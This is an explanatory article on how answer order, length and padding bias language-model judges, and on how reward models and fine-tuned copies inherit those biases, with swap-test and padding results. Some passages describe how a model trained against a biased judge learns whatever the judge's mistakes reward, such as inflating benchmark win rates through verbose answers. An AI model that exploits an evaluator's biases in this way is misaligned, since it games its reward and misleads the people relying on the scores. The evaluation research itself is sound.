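# How length, position and authorship sway language-model judges, and what a model trained to copy their verdicts learns

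## What a language-model judge does and what it means to copy one

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to compare or score answers from people or other models. Its verdict is a choice of the better answer, a tie, or a score. Such judges spread because older methods worked poorly for open-ended text. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text, which is little help when a question has many good answers. A prompted model can apply criteria written in plain language and judge large numbers of answers quickly.

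You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic arrangement as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the item under evaluation, $C$ is the rest of the material in the prompt (the question, the criteria, sometimes a reference answer) and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Beyond $x$ and $C$ the judge has only what it absorbed in its own training. It cannot run a program to see whether the program works, or look up whether a dosage is current. Newer "agentic" judges can make such checks, but You and colleagues consider the plain arrangement still well suited to open-ended answers.

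### Comparing and scoring

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the two main formats. In pairwise comparison the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer scoring it receives one answer and gives it a number, in their prompt from 1 to 10. A pairwise prompt, much shortened and with one of their test questions filled in, runs like this:

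> Decide which of the two answers below is better. Ignore their order and length. Explain briefly, then give your verdict: A, B or tie. The question is how much 5 novels at 20 dollars each, 3 history books at 30 and 2 philosophy books at 45 cost in total. Answer A is 115 dollars. Answer B is 295 dollars.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, chose B. In its explanation, it correctly calculated the costs of the three groups of books as 100, 90 and 90 dollars, but then added them up to 295. The sum is 280, so both answers are wrong. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question without the two answers, it got 280. Its verdict had the right form and included worked reasoning, but relied on an error it had picked up from an answer it was grading.

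The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 per question for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores require only one judgment per answer but may miss a small difference between two good answers. The two formats often give the same result. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turned single scores into pairwise verdicts by checking which answer had scored higher, and these verdicts matched the judges' direct comparisons in 88.7% of cases on average.

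A judge's scores also depend on the rating scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Changing only the range of available numbers shifted the average gap between model and human ratings by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. So it makes sense to think of a judge as a model together with its prompt.

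### What the verdicts are for

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows a common division of the uses of language-model judges into evaluating models, building data and improving models. In evaluation, a judge usually compares the answers of many models, which are then ranked by the share of comparisons they win. As an example of building data, *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at PayPal that sorts transcripts of an AI coding assistant at work. Its labels help decide which transcripts are used to train an in-house model.

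A judge helps improve a model mainly by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that score higher. A program can compute the reward for a sum, but not for helpful advice. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge to score open-ended helpfulness and then optimising a model against it. The developers had compared the judge only with labels from other models, never with the preferences of Indian-language users. The judge also was not given the model's hidden reasoning, which drifted in length during training.

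A wrong verdict on a leaderboard makes one model lose a comparison it should have won, but if a judge keeps making the same kind of mistake during training, the model being trained learns to produce whatever that mistake rewards.

### Three named effects

Zheng and colleagues were the first to name three such mistakes together. Position bias is the influence of an answer's place in the prompt on the judge's verdict. It can be measured as the position effect, a change of verdict when only the order of the answers changes. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no clearer or more accurate. It shows up as a length effect, a change of verdict when the length changes but the useful content stays the same. Self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants.

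The experiments showed that an answer's position and length affect a judge's verdict. The data were too limited to establish self-preference, because a judge's own answers may be better, and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Copies and why people make them

A trained copy is a model that has learned to reproduce an evaluator's verdicts from examples of them. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The developer gathers questions, has several models answer them, and obtains evaluations of the answers from a strong judge or from people. The developer then writes a prompt template for the chosen format and fine-tunes a smaller open model, continuing its training on these examples until it produces similar evaluations. The developer pays for the verdicts only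 once. For *JudgeLM* (2023), an early copy of GPT-4, 100,000 judgments cost about 4,000 dollars, or four cents each.

PayPal had about 148,000 session records to sort. One pass with a frontier judge, meaning one of the most capable models on the market, would have cost about 1,000 dollars and taken about 73 hours. Weng and colleagues instead kept an existing model frozen and trained a small set of added weights, under 1% of the total. The resulting model judges 1,000 sessions in about three minutes for six cents, roughly a hundredth of the frontier judge's price. PayPal also wanted its own judge because the transcripts contain source code and internal addresses that must stay inside the company, and because a hosted model can change without notice, while the company can keep its own copy fixed.

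Reinforcement learning is another reason to copy a judge. It needs a reward for every answer the model tries, and a copy that returns a number immediately is better suited to this than a judge that writes a paragraph first.

Copies differ in what they output. Like the original, a fine-tuned judge reads a prompt and writes a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. But it loses some flexibility. The four fine-tuned judges that Huang and colleagues tested did well in the format they were trained on and much worse in others.

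A reward model writes nothing. It gives each answer $a$ to a question $q$ a single score $R(q,a)$, and Sun and colleagues give the common training objective, which lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big)$$

over pairs in which $a^+$ is the preferred answer and $a^-$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that $a^+$ wins. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Whoever labelled the pairs is the evaluator that the reward model copies, whether that was a group of people or a judge. Its criteria come entirely from those pairs, since no prompt states them. The formula also places no condition on how the scores come apart: any property that tends to separate preferred from rejected answers, length included, will lower the loss.

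A typed decision model falls between the two. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a text, one or more questions and a finite list of options for each question, and returns a probability for every option without writing text. The caller sets the options with each request, so the same model can choose between two answers or sort a support ticket. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that, at the median, a 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as a decision model and takes six times as long. They also point out that an irrelevant cue can change the probability without changing the verdict, which matters when someone uses the probability as a reward. Only some decision models are copies of judges. PayPal's is one, because a frontier judge supplied its training labels.

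### The verdict, the quality and the surface

A verdict records the judge's assessment of the answers, which can differ from their quality. Researchers estimate quality with a reference label, an independent standard such as a human preference or a verifiably correct answer. Zheng and colleagues did much to make language-model judges credible when they found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the pairs where neither side called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

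Raw agreement flatters a judge, though, since two raters who guess will sometimes coincide. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. On the questions from Zheng and colleagues, the best of their 21 judges matched the human label 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of only 0.51. (Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% leaves out.) They separate both measures from repeatability. A judge that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly and know nothing about quality, and two of their judges did combine very high repeatability with a marked position effect.

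Many studies never compare the judge with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8% of language-generation papers that used a judge checked it against human judgment. Sometimes the judge is compared with other models instead. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, uses the majority vote of three stronger models as its gold labels. A high score on such labels shows that the judge agrees with those models, but they may all be making the same mistake.

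Surface features are properties that a simple program can measure without assessing content, such as an answer's length, its formatting or its place in the prompt. They are hard to separate from quality in ordinary data because the two are often correlated. A careful answer tends to be longer than a careless one, so a judge that weighs content and a judge that counts words will agree on many pairs. Distinguishing the two judges requires pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

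A "low-complexity evaluator", in this sense, is one whose verdicts a short rule can reproduce, whatever the size of the model behind them. The PayPal judge partly fits this definition. It decided whether a session was coding work from a summary of the transcript, which gave the opening words of the request, counts of turns and tools, and the types of file involved. Weng and colleagues tried a rule that labels a session as coding if it touched any file type or used an editing tool. On a test set that was half coding sessions, the rule agreed with the judge 73.5% of the time, compared with 83 to 85% for the models trained to copy the judge.

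A short rule can be a good one. "Accept the answer if the total is 280" is very short, and it is exactly right for the bookstore question. A short rule becomes a concern when it depends on surface features of the answer, such as its length.

### What 90% agreement leaves open

Suppose a judge matches the reference labels on 80% of pairs, and a copy matches the judge on 90%. How good is the copy?

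Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 pairs, with no ties, and its copy disagrees with it on 10. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the copy is right when it disagrees with a wrong verdict and wrong when it disagrees with a right one. If all 10 disagreements fall among the judge's 20 errors, the copy corrects half of them and matches the labels on 90 pairs. If all 10 fall among the 80 pairs the judge got right, the copy repeats all 20 errors, adds 10 of its own and matches the labels on 70. If the disagreements were scattered at random, about 2 would fall among the errors and 8 among the correct verdicts, so the copy would match the labels on about 74.

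In general, let $a$ be the judge's match with the labels, $d$ the share of pairs on which the copy departs from the judge, and $x$ the share on which it departs from a wrong verdict. The copy's own match with the labels is then

$$a - d + 2x.$$

Agreement with the judge determines $d$ but does not determine $x$. Sun and colleagues' best pairwise copy of a recent judge matched the original on 87% of verdicts. If the original were right 80% of the time, the copy's accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 93%. For PayPal, $a$ is also unknown, because Weng and colleagues measured accuracy only against the frontier judge's labels. In the worked example, a perfect copy would be right exactly 80% of the time, because it would repeat all 20 of the judge's errors. This would settle its accuracy only for those pairs, with whatever link between length and quality they happened to contain.

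Huang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of *JudgeLM* reached 82% on its own test set, which GPT-4 had labelled, while a later version of GPT-4 reached 84%. They then tested both models on four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is more fluent or longer. *JudgeLM* chose correctly in 23 to 47% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64 and 77%. They concluded that fine-tuning had turned the model into a classifier fitted to one task.

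The original judge did much better than the copy on those pairs, so the copy had evidently learned something simpler than what the judge was doing, as neural networks often do in training. The difference barely showed on the ordinary test set, so a copy that matches its judge there may still not have captured quality.

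## Measuring the effect of answer order

The position effect is the easiest of the three effects to measure because the test needs no reference labels. Swapping two answers doesn't change their quality, so if a judge prefers one answer in the original order and the other after the swap, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever answer is better.

### The swap test

The letters in the prompt can mislead here. A judge that picks A in both orders has preferred two different answers, because the answer labelled A has changed. So the test compares which answer won, not which letter. Lukassen and colleagues run it like this:

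1. Send the judge a question with two answers and note which answer wins.
2. Send exactly the same prompt again.
3. Swap the two answers and send the prompt once more.
4. Over all pairs, count how often the winner in step 2 differs from the winner in step 1, and how often the winner in step 3 does.
5. Subtract the first count from the second.

The repetition is needed because many judges give different verdicts on the same input, even with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero. Some of the verdicts that flip after the answers are swapped would have flipped anyway.

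For pair $i$ out of $n$, let $y_i$ be the original verdict, $y'_i$ the verdict on the repeated prompt and $\hat{y}_i$ the verdict after the swap, each recorded as the winning answer. The consistency rate CR is the share of verdicts that survive repetition, and the robustness rate RR is the share that survive the swap:

$$CR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(y'_i = y_i), \qquad RR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i).$$

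The excess is the difference between the two flip rates,

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR.$$

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. It gives the same verdict on 90 of them when the comparison is repeated and on 74 when the answers are swapped, so CR is 0.90 and RR is 0.74. The excess is 0.16 because the swap changes 26 verdicts, but about 10 would have changed without it.

The excess is a cautious estimate. Say that order alone would reverse 20 of the 100 verdicts, and that chance reverses 10 in every 100. Chance then also hits about 2 of the 20, and since there are only two possible verdicts, a verdict reversed twice is back where it started. That leaves 18 visible flips. Chance adds about 8 among the other 80 pairs, which makes 26 in total and an excess of 16, four short of the true 20. If $q$ is the share that order reverses and $r = 1 - CR$ is the share that chance reverses, and the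 two act independently, then

$$E = q(1 - 2r).$$

If they tend to affect the same pairs, such as close calls, the excess falls further below $q$. It cannot rise above $q$ as long as chance flips are as common after a swap as after a repetition. The shortfall is negligible for a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated.

### From 37 flips in 100 to 6 or fewer

Lukassen and colleagues applied the test to 439 questions, from coding to role play, taken from public preference-training datasets. Each question came with a preferred and a rejected answer, and they put the preferred one first in half of the pairs. They compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. They instructed each judge to ignore the order of the answers, write a short explanation and then choose A or B, with no ties allowed.

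| Judge | Same verdict when repeated (%) | Same verdict when swapped (%) | Excess per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 96 | 59 | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95 | 74 | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 98 | 95 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 96 | 93 | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 97 | 96 | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 91 | 85 | 6 (2 to 10) |
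| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 91 | 85 | 6 (2 to 9) |

Both older judges favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer 42 percentage points less often when that answer came second than when it came first. The instruction to ignore order evidently did not prevent this bias.

The last two rows show why the subtraction matters. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 each changed 15 of 100 verdicts when the answers were swapped, but they also changed 9 when the order stayed the same. Lukassen and colleagues count an effect as a bias only when its whole interval lies above 5 per 100, and none of the 2026 judges meets that condition. For Qwen and Haiku, the interval reaches 9 or 10, so a moderate effect remains possible. All the questions were public, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

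### Close pairs

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, reports much more worrying results. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same slot both times, and so reversed their verdict, on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

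Those rates include flips that would have happened by chance. Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts for a subset of 50 articles, with the summaries placed before the article. Subtracting the repetition rate from the swap rate gives a rough estimate of the swap's effect in that layout. GPT-4o-mini reversed 46% of its verdicts after a swap and changed under 2% on repetition, a difference of about 44 percentage points. The difference is about 36 points for GPT-5-mini, about 29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and only about 9 for GPT-OSS-120b, because 15% of that model's verdicts changed on repetition alone. Chance therefore explains most of GPT-OSS-120b's flips but rather few of the other judges' flips.

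Forced choice cannot explain the gap between the two studies either, since neither set of judges could declare a tie. The judges did differ, as those in the summary study were models from 2024 and 2025. Their prompt asked for a verdict without a written explanation and did not warn them about order.

The two summaries in each pair were also unusually similar, close to being paraphrases of each other. Zarei and colleagues had made the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all came within 10% of the same target length. Their explanation is that a judge forced to choose between almost indistinguishable candidates falls back on order. They had no human labels to test this with, and the pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar in wording than the pairs whose verdicts did not.

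In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language-model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. They found that the position effect was not random variation. It depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the parts of the prompt.

What seems to count is the gap that the judge can detect. Norman and colleagues compared flip rates on MT-Bench, the general questions from Zheng and colleagues, with those on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. A right and a wrong answer are far apart in quality, but a judge that cannot solve the problem has no way to see it. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest agreement with the correct labels, went from about 4% to 2%. (These rates include chance flips,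 and repeatability also fell slightly on the harder set, so the rise in the averages is probably a little smaller than it looks.)

The favoured slot can also change with the layout of the prompt. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the article before the summaries, it chose the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%. When it read the summaries first, it chose the first slot in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. Zarei and colleagues found that the judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. A position effect measured with one prompt template may therefore shrink or reverse with another.

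### Repeatable and wrong

Norman and colleagues found both very high repeatability and a marked position effect in two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen 3 8B scored highest of the judges they tested for repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement. But swapping the answers flipped 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 on MT-Bench, and swapping the answers flipped 12% of its verdicts there and 22% on JudgeBench.

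The summary measure of position bias is the distance between one half and the share of wins for the first-placed answer. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The flip rates are easier to interpret. If every verdict names a winner, this distance can be at most half the flip rate. Qwen's 0.192 is above that limit, so something else, probably ties, has affected it.

Another of their judges, Minimax M2.7, flipped 18% of its MT-Bench verdicts after a swap, almost the same share as Qwen 3 8B. But its repeatability was only 0.888, so a good part of its flips would have happened without any swap, while nearly all of Qwen's were caused by the change in order. Both the flip rate and the repeatability are needed to see this difference.

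The swap test can't detect a preference for longer answers. A judge that chose only by word count would pick the longer answer in either order, so its excess would be zero.

### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and combine the results. This doubles the cost. With plain verdicts, the rule is to keep the winner if both orders agree and otherwise to declare a tie. With a score or a probability, the two values can be averaged. If $P_1(x)$ is the probability that answer $x$ is better when it stands first and $P_2(x)$ the probability when it stands second, the combined value is

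$$\bar{P}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_1(x) + P_2(x)\big).$$

Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the position effect, because swapping the answers only exchanges the two terms in the average. It also preserves more information than the tie rule. An answer that gets 0.9 when placed first and 0.4 when placed second has one win and one loss. The tie rule records this as a tie, but the answer wins on its average of 0.65. When Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities this way for typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

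The tie rule has had more mixed results. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Shi and colleagues), tried it on five judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, agreement with the human labels rose for all five, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, though none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features, accuracy fell for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik concludes that the rule discards correct verdicts on clear-cut cases and advises against using it for such data.

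Much of this drop comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a labelled winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. If a judge changes its verdict on 22 of 100 pairs when the answers are swapped, and the better answer comes first about half the time, then in a single order it gets about 11 of those 22 right, as a coin toss would. Recording all 22 as ties makes them all errors, so accuracy drops by about 11 points, which is roughly what GPT-4o lost. The ties also replace about 11 wrong verdicts, but the scoring gives no credit for that. If a tie were worth half a point, the expected accuracy would not change.

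So the tie rule is reasonable when tied pairs can be set aside, but a poor choice when every pair needs a winner. A better prompt reduces the number of ties. With a minimal prompt, Soumik found that the rule produced ties on 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's MT-Bench comparisons. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, the tie rate fell to 13%, and agreement with the human labels rose from 59% to 70%.

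Letting the judge declare a tie seems simpler, and it appears to work when the answers are identical. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of identical answers with a tie option, and none favoured a slot by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. They included GPT-4o, which had an excess of 21 in the forced-choice test on real pairs. However, identical texts are easy to spot, so this result is little evidence of how the judges would treat answers that differ slightly.

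On the closely matched summaries, the tie option raised inconsistency in six of eight settings. Zarei and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge reversed its verdict or declared a tie in only one of the two orders. When the article came first, the option cut GPT-5-mini's reversals from 27% of pairs to 13%, but on another 26% the model chose a winner in one order and a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the option, yet mentioning it in the prompt raised the model's reversals from 53% to 70% in the same layout.

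Combining a tie option with written notes did reduce inconsistency. The judge first wrote notes assessing each summary separately on four criteria, then compared the two on each criterion with those notes in the prompt. Inconsistency fell by 44 to 65% relative to the same criterion-by-criterion comparison with neither addition. Much of this drop came from the judge abstaining. It declared a tie in both orders in more than half of the comparisons, and picked the same winner twice in only 9 to 29%.

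### What a copy makes of order

A reward model scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers cannot affect its scores. Lukassen and colleagues therefore could not include reward models in a test like this. For the same reason, a reward model trained on the verdicts of a judge with a strong position effect cannot reproduce that effect.

If the developer shuffles the order at random, the effect reaches the copy as label noise. On a pair where order decides the verdict, the label depends on which answer the shuffle happened to put first. Let $f$ be the share of such pairs for a judge that otherwise repeats itself. The copy can match the judge on all the remaining pairs but only on half of these, so its agreement with single-order verdicts cannot exceed

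$$1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

At GPT-3.5 Turbo's excess, $f = 0.37$, the ceiling is a little over 80%. At $f = 0.03$, the ceiling is above 98%. A reward model that matches an order-sensitive judge on 80% of verdicts may therefore have learned everything it could about that judge.

The noise does not teach the copy a false rule. For a score gap $g$ between two answers that win equally often, the training loss from the previous section becomes

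$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is smallest at $g = 0$. The labels pull the two scores together, and the copy treats the answers as about equally good. Since order tends to decide close pairs, that is often a fair assessment. In practice a pair usually gets only one label, so the cancelling has to happen across many similar pairs, and the developer pays for the noise with a larger training set.

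All of this depends on shuffling the order of the answers. Suppose a developer always puts one model's answers first and uses a judge that favours the first slot. The reward model still isn't given the slot, but it can detect that model's style and will learn to reward it. A fine-tuned judge or a decision model is given both answers in one prompt, so it can learn the preference for the first slot directly.

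The worst case is data in which the better answer always comes first. The data released with CALM, a 2025 collection of bias tests for judges, has this order, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled it when they built on CALM. On the shuffled pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer 56% of the time. Its preference for the first answer was strong enough that it would have scored roughly 75% in the original order and roughly 36% with the better answer always second. If a model trained to copy verdicts sees both answers, it could get every label in such a dataset right by always choosing the first, and no test on data in the same order would reveal this.

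Norman and colleagues found the same arrangement in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models, whose standard loader for prompted judges puts every preferred answer in position A. Plain accuracy doesn't reveal this, but Cohen's kappa does. When every label is A, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share of verdicts for A, so the numerator $p_o - p_e$ is zero for every judge, however accurate. After they randomised the order, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

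## Measuring the effect of length and formatting

The effect of length is harder to isolate than the effect of position. Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, which leaves their text unchanged, but making an answer longer or shorter usually adds or removes something, even if only repetition. They work around this problem in three ways. They count how often the longer answer wins, pad or trim an answer while trying to keep its content the same, or fit a regression to a large number of verdicts to estimate how much of the outcome is associated with length.

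### How often the longer answer wins

Counting how often the longer answer wins is the easiest method because it needs no new answers or verdicts, but the result is ambiguous, since careful answers tend to be longer. If the longer answer wins 65 of 100 comparisons, the judge may favor length, or the longer answer may be better in those 65 pairs.

Comparing the judge with people helps a little. If people chose the longer answer in 58 of the same pairs, only the gap of seven between them and the judge needs explaining. But people may be biased toward longer answers too. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

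They suggest splitting the quality that a rater sees in an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the rater will accept the answer at all. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and has nothing to do with length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the answer contains that the question alone would not let anyone predict. For an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ and a rater $e$, they assume

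$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x),$$

where $Q$ is quality, $D$ desirability and $H$ information mass. A probability and an entropy have no common unit, so the formula is more useful for sorting influences than for calculating anything.

The experiments used GPT-4 both to answer 805 instructions and to judge the answers. Repeating an answer three times adds length but no information, and the repeated answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Asking GPT-4 for detailed answers raised the win rate against its ordinary answers to 65.8%, and asking for concise ones lowered it to 16.0%. Human raters showed a similar preference for detail, with win rates of 61.6% and 10.8%. Illogical or biased answers of about the same length as the originals lost heavily. GPT-4 therefore favored added content but not plain repetition, although three identical copies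 are about the easiest padding to detect.

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for 21 judges on MT-Bench. This measure is closely related to the simple count and runs from −1 to 1. No judge's correlation exceeded 0.011, and 17 of the 21 were below 0.005. They concluded that a preference for long answers should no longer be treated as the main concern when people check judges with standard pairwise prompts, but warned against extending this conclusion to other prompts and tasks.

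These correlations are puzzlingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation about 0.02 away from zero, even if a judge ignored length. The same judges matched the human labels on 79 to 85% of the pairs without ties, so any link between length and human preference in the data should also have appeared in their verdicts. Norman and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, which may explain the small correlations. If the calculation kept the original length difference for both runs, a preference for longer answers would count once as positive and once as negative, and cancel out.

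MT-Bench answers are also short. They average 194 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The research reports, surveys and other long documents in that paper's own benchmark average more than 9,000 tokens. The paper tests how well judges agree with experts on these documents but does not measure a length effect, so what follows applies to answers of a few paragraphs at most.

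### Padding and trimming

A test that adds words without adding content fits the definition of a length effect more closely. Soumik paired 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to add elaboration but no new facts. Five judges compared each answer with its expansion and could declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no preference gets 0.

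Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.28 in either direction. Llama and Gemini Pro clearly preferred the padded versions. Claude chose the shorter version only six more times than the longer one, which may be chance.

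Norman and colleagues had also tested Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found correlations of 0.001 and 0.003. A judge can therefore show a correlation near zero on ordinary pairs and still strongly prefer padding.

Soumik also ran the opposite test, cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length at sentence boundaries. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%, so the test can't reveal a preference for length. It can check whether judges that seem to dislike padding simply favour shorter answers. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, since it chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

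Practitioners mostly want to know whether padding can make the worse answer win. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo lengthened one of the two with redundant phrases without changing the facts. One padded answer to a sum about the price of a pen ends with "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly \$1." In the CALM data, only the worse answer is padded. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one in a separate test, which turned out to matter a great deal.

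| Judge | Accuracy without padding (%) | Worse answer padded (%) | Better answer padded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86 | 72 | 95 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 94 | 98 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 96 | 97 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 97 | 98 | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 98 | 99 | 81 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, so its accuracy falls when the worse answer is padded. The five 2026 judges are biased against padding, so their accuracy rises slightly when the worse answer is padded and falls by 10 to 19 points when the better answer is padded. A benchmark that pads only worse answers would have missed this bias in all five and made them look immune to padding.

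Padding the better answer produced an excess of 10 to 19 changed verdicts per 100 in each of the 2026 judges, and each interval lies entirely above 5. Swapping the order of the answers produced an excess of no more than 6 in any of them. Length now changes more of these judges' verdicts than order does, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore both.

Some of these changed verdicts may not be errors. The better answer had been better only in clarity and coherence, and redundant phrases make an answer less clear, so a person could reasonably turn against the padded version. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the padded pairs and compared the judges with the labels from before the padding. GPT-6.1 Sol's drop from 94% to 75% therefore combines a reaction to length with what may be a fair reaction to worse writing.

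The two padding studies probably found opposite effects for several reasons. Soumik's judges were released in 2024 and 2025, were given a minimal prompt and compared an answer with an expanded version of itself. The judges that punished padding were newer, were told to disregard length and compared two different answers. The padding also differed, and elaboration can look thorough while repetition rarely does. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and padding hardly changed its verdicts in either. The direction of the effect has to be checked for each judge, and the effect is hard to correct with a prompt. Soumik tried several prompting and voting strategies, but none reduced the preference for longer answers in all models.

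Unlike order, length is a property of each answer on its own, so a reward model trained on the verdicts can learn the judge's preference for longer or shorter answers. Length can also shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. When Lukassen and colleagues gave typed decision models the padded versions of the better answers, the probability moved by more than 0.10 on 21% of the prompts where the verdict stayed the same.

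### The length-controlled win rate

A leaderboard already holds thousands of verdicts on answers of many lengths. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses them to estimate what a judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, consists of the same 805 instructions that Hu and colleagues used. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

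Developers could easily raise this figure. The baseline model by definition has a 50% win rate against its own ordinary answers. Instructing it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and instructing it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Dubois and colleagues fit the following formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}\big(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

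Here $q(y=1)$ is the predicted probability that the answer $z_m$ of the tested model $m$ beats the answer $z_b$ of the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The function $\sigma$, also used in the reward-model loss, turns any number into a probability.

- The model term is the general gap in strength between the two models.
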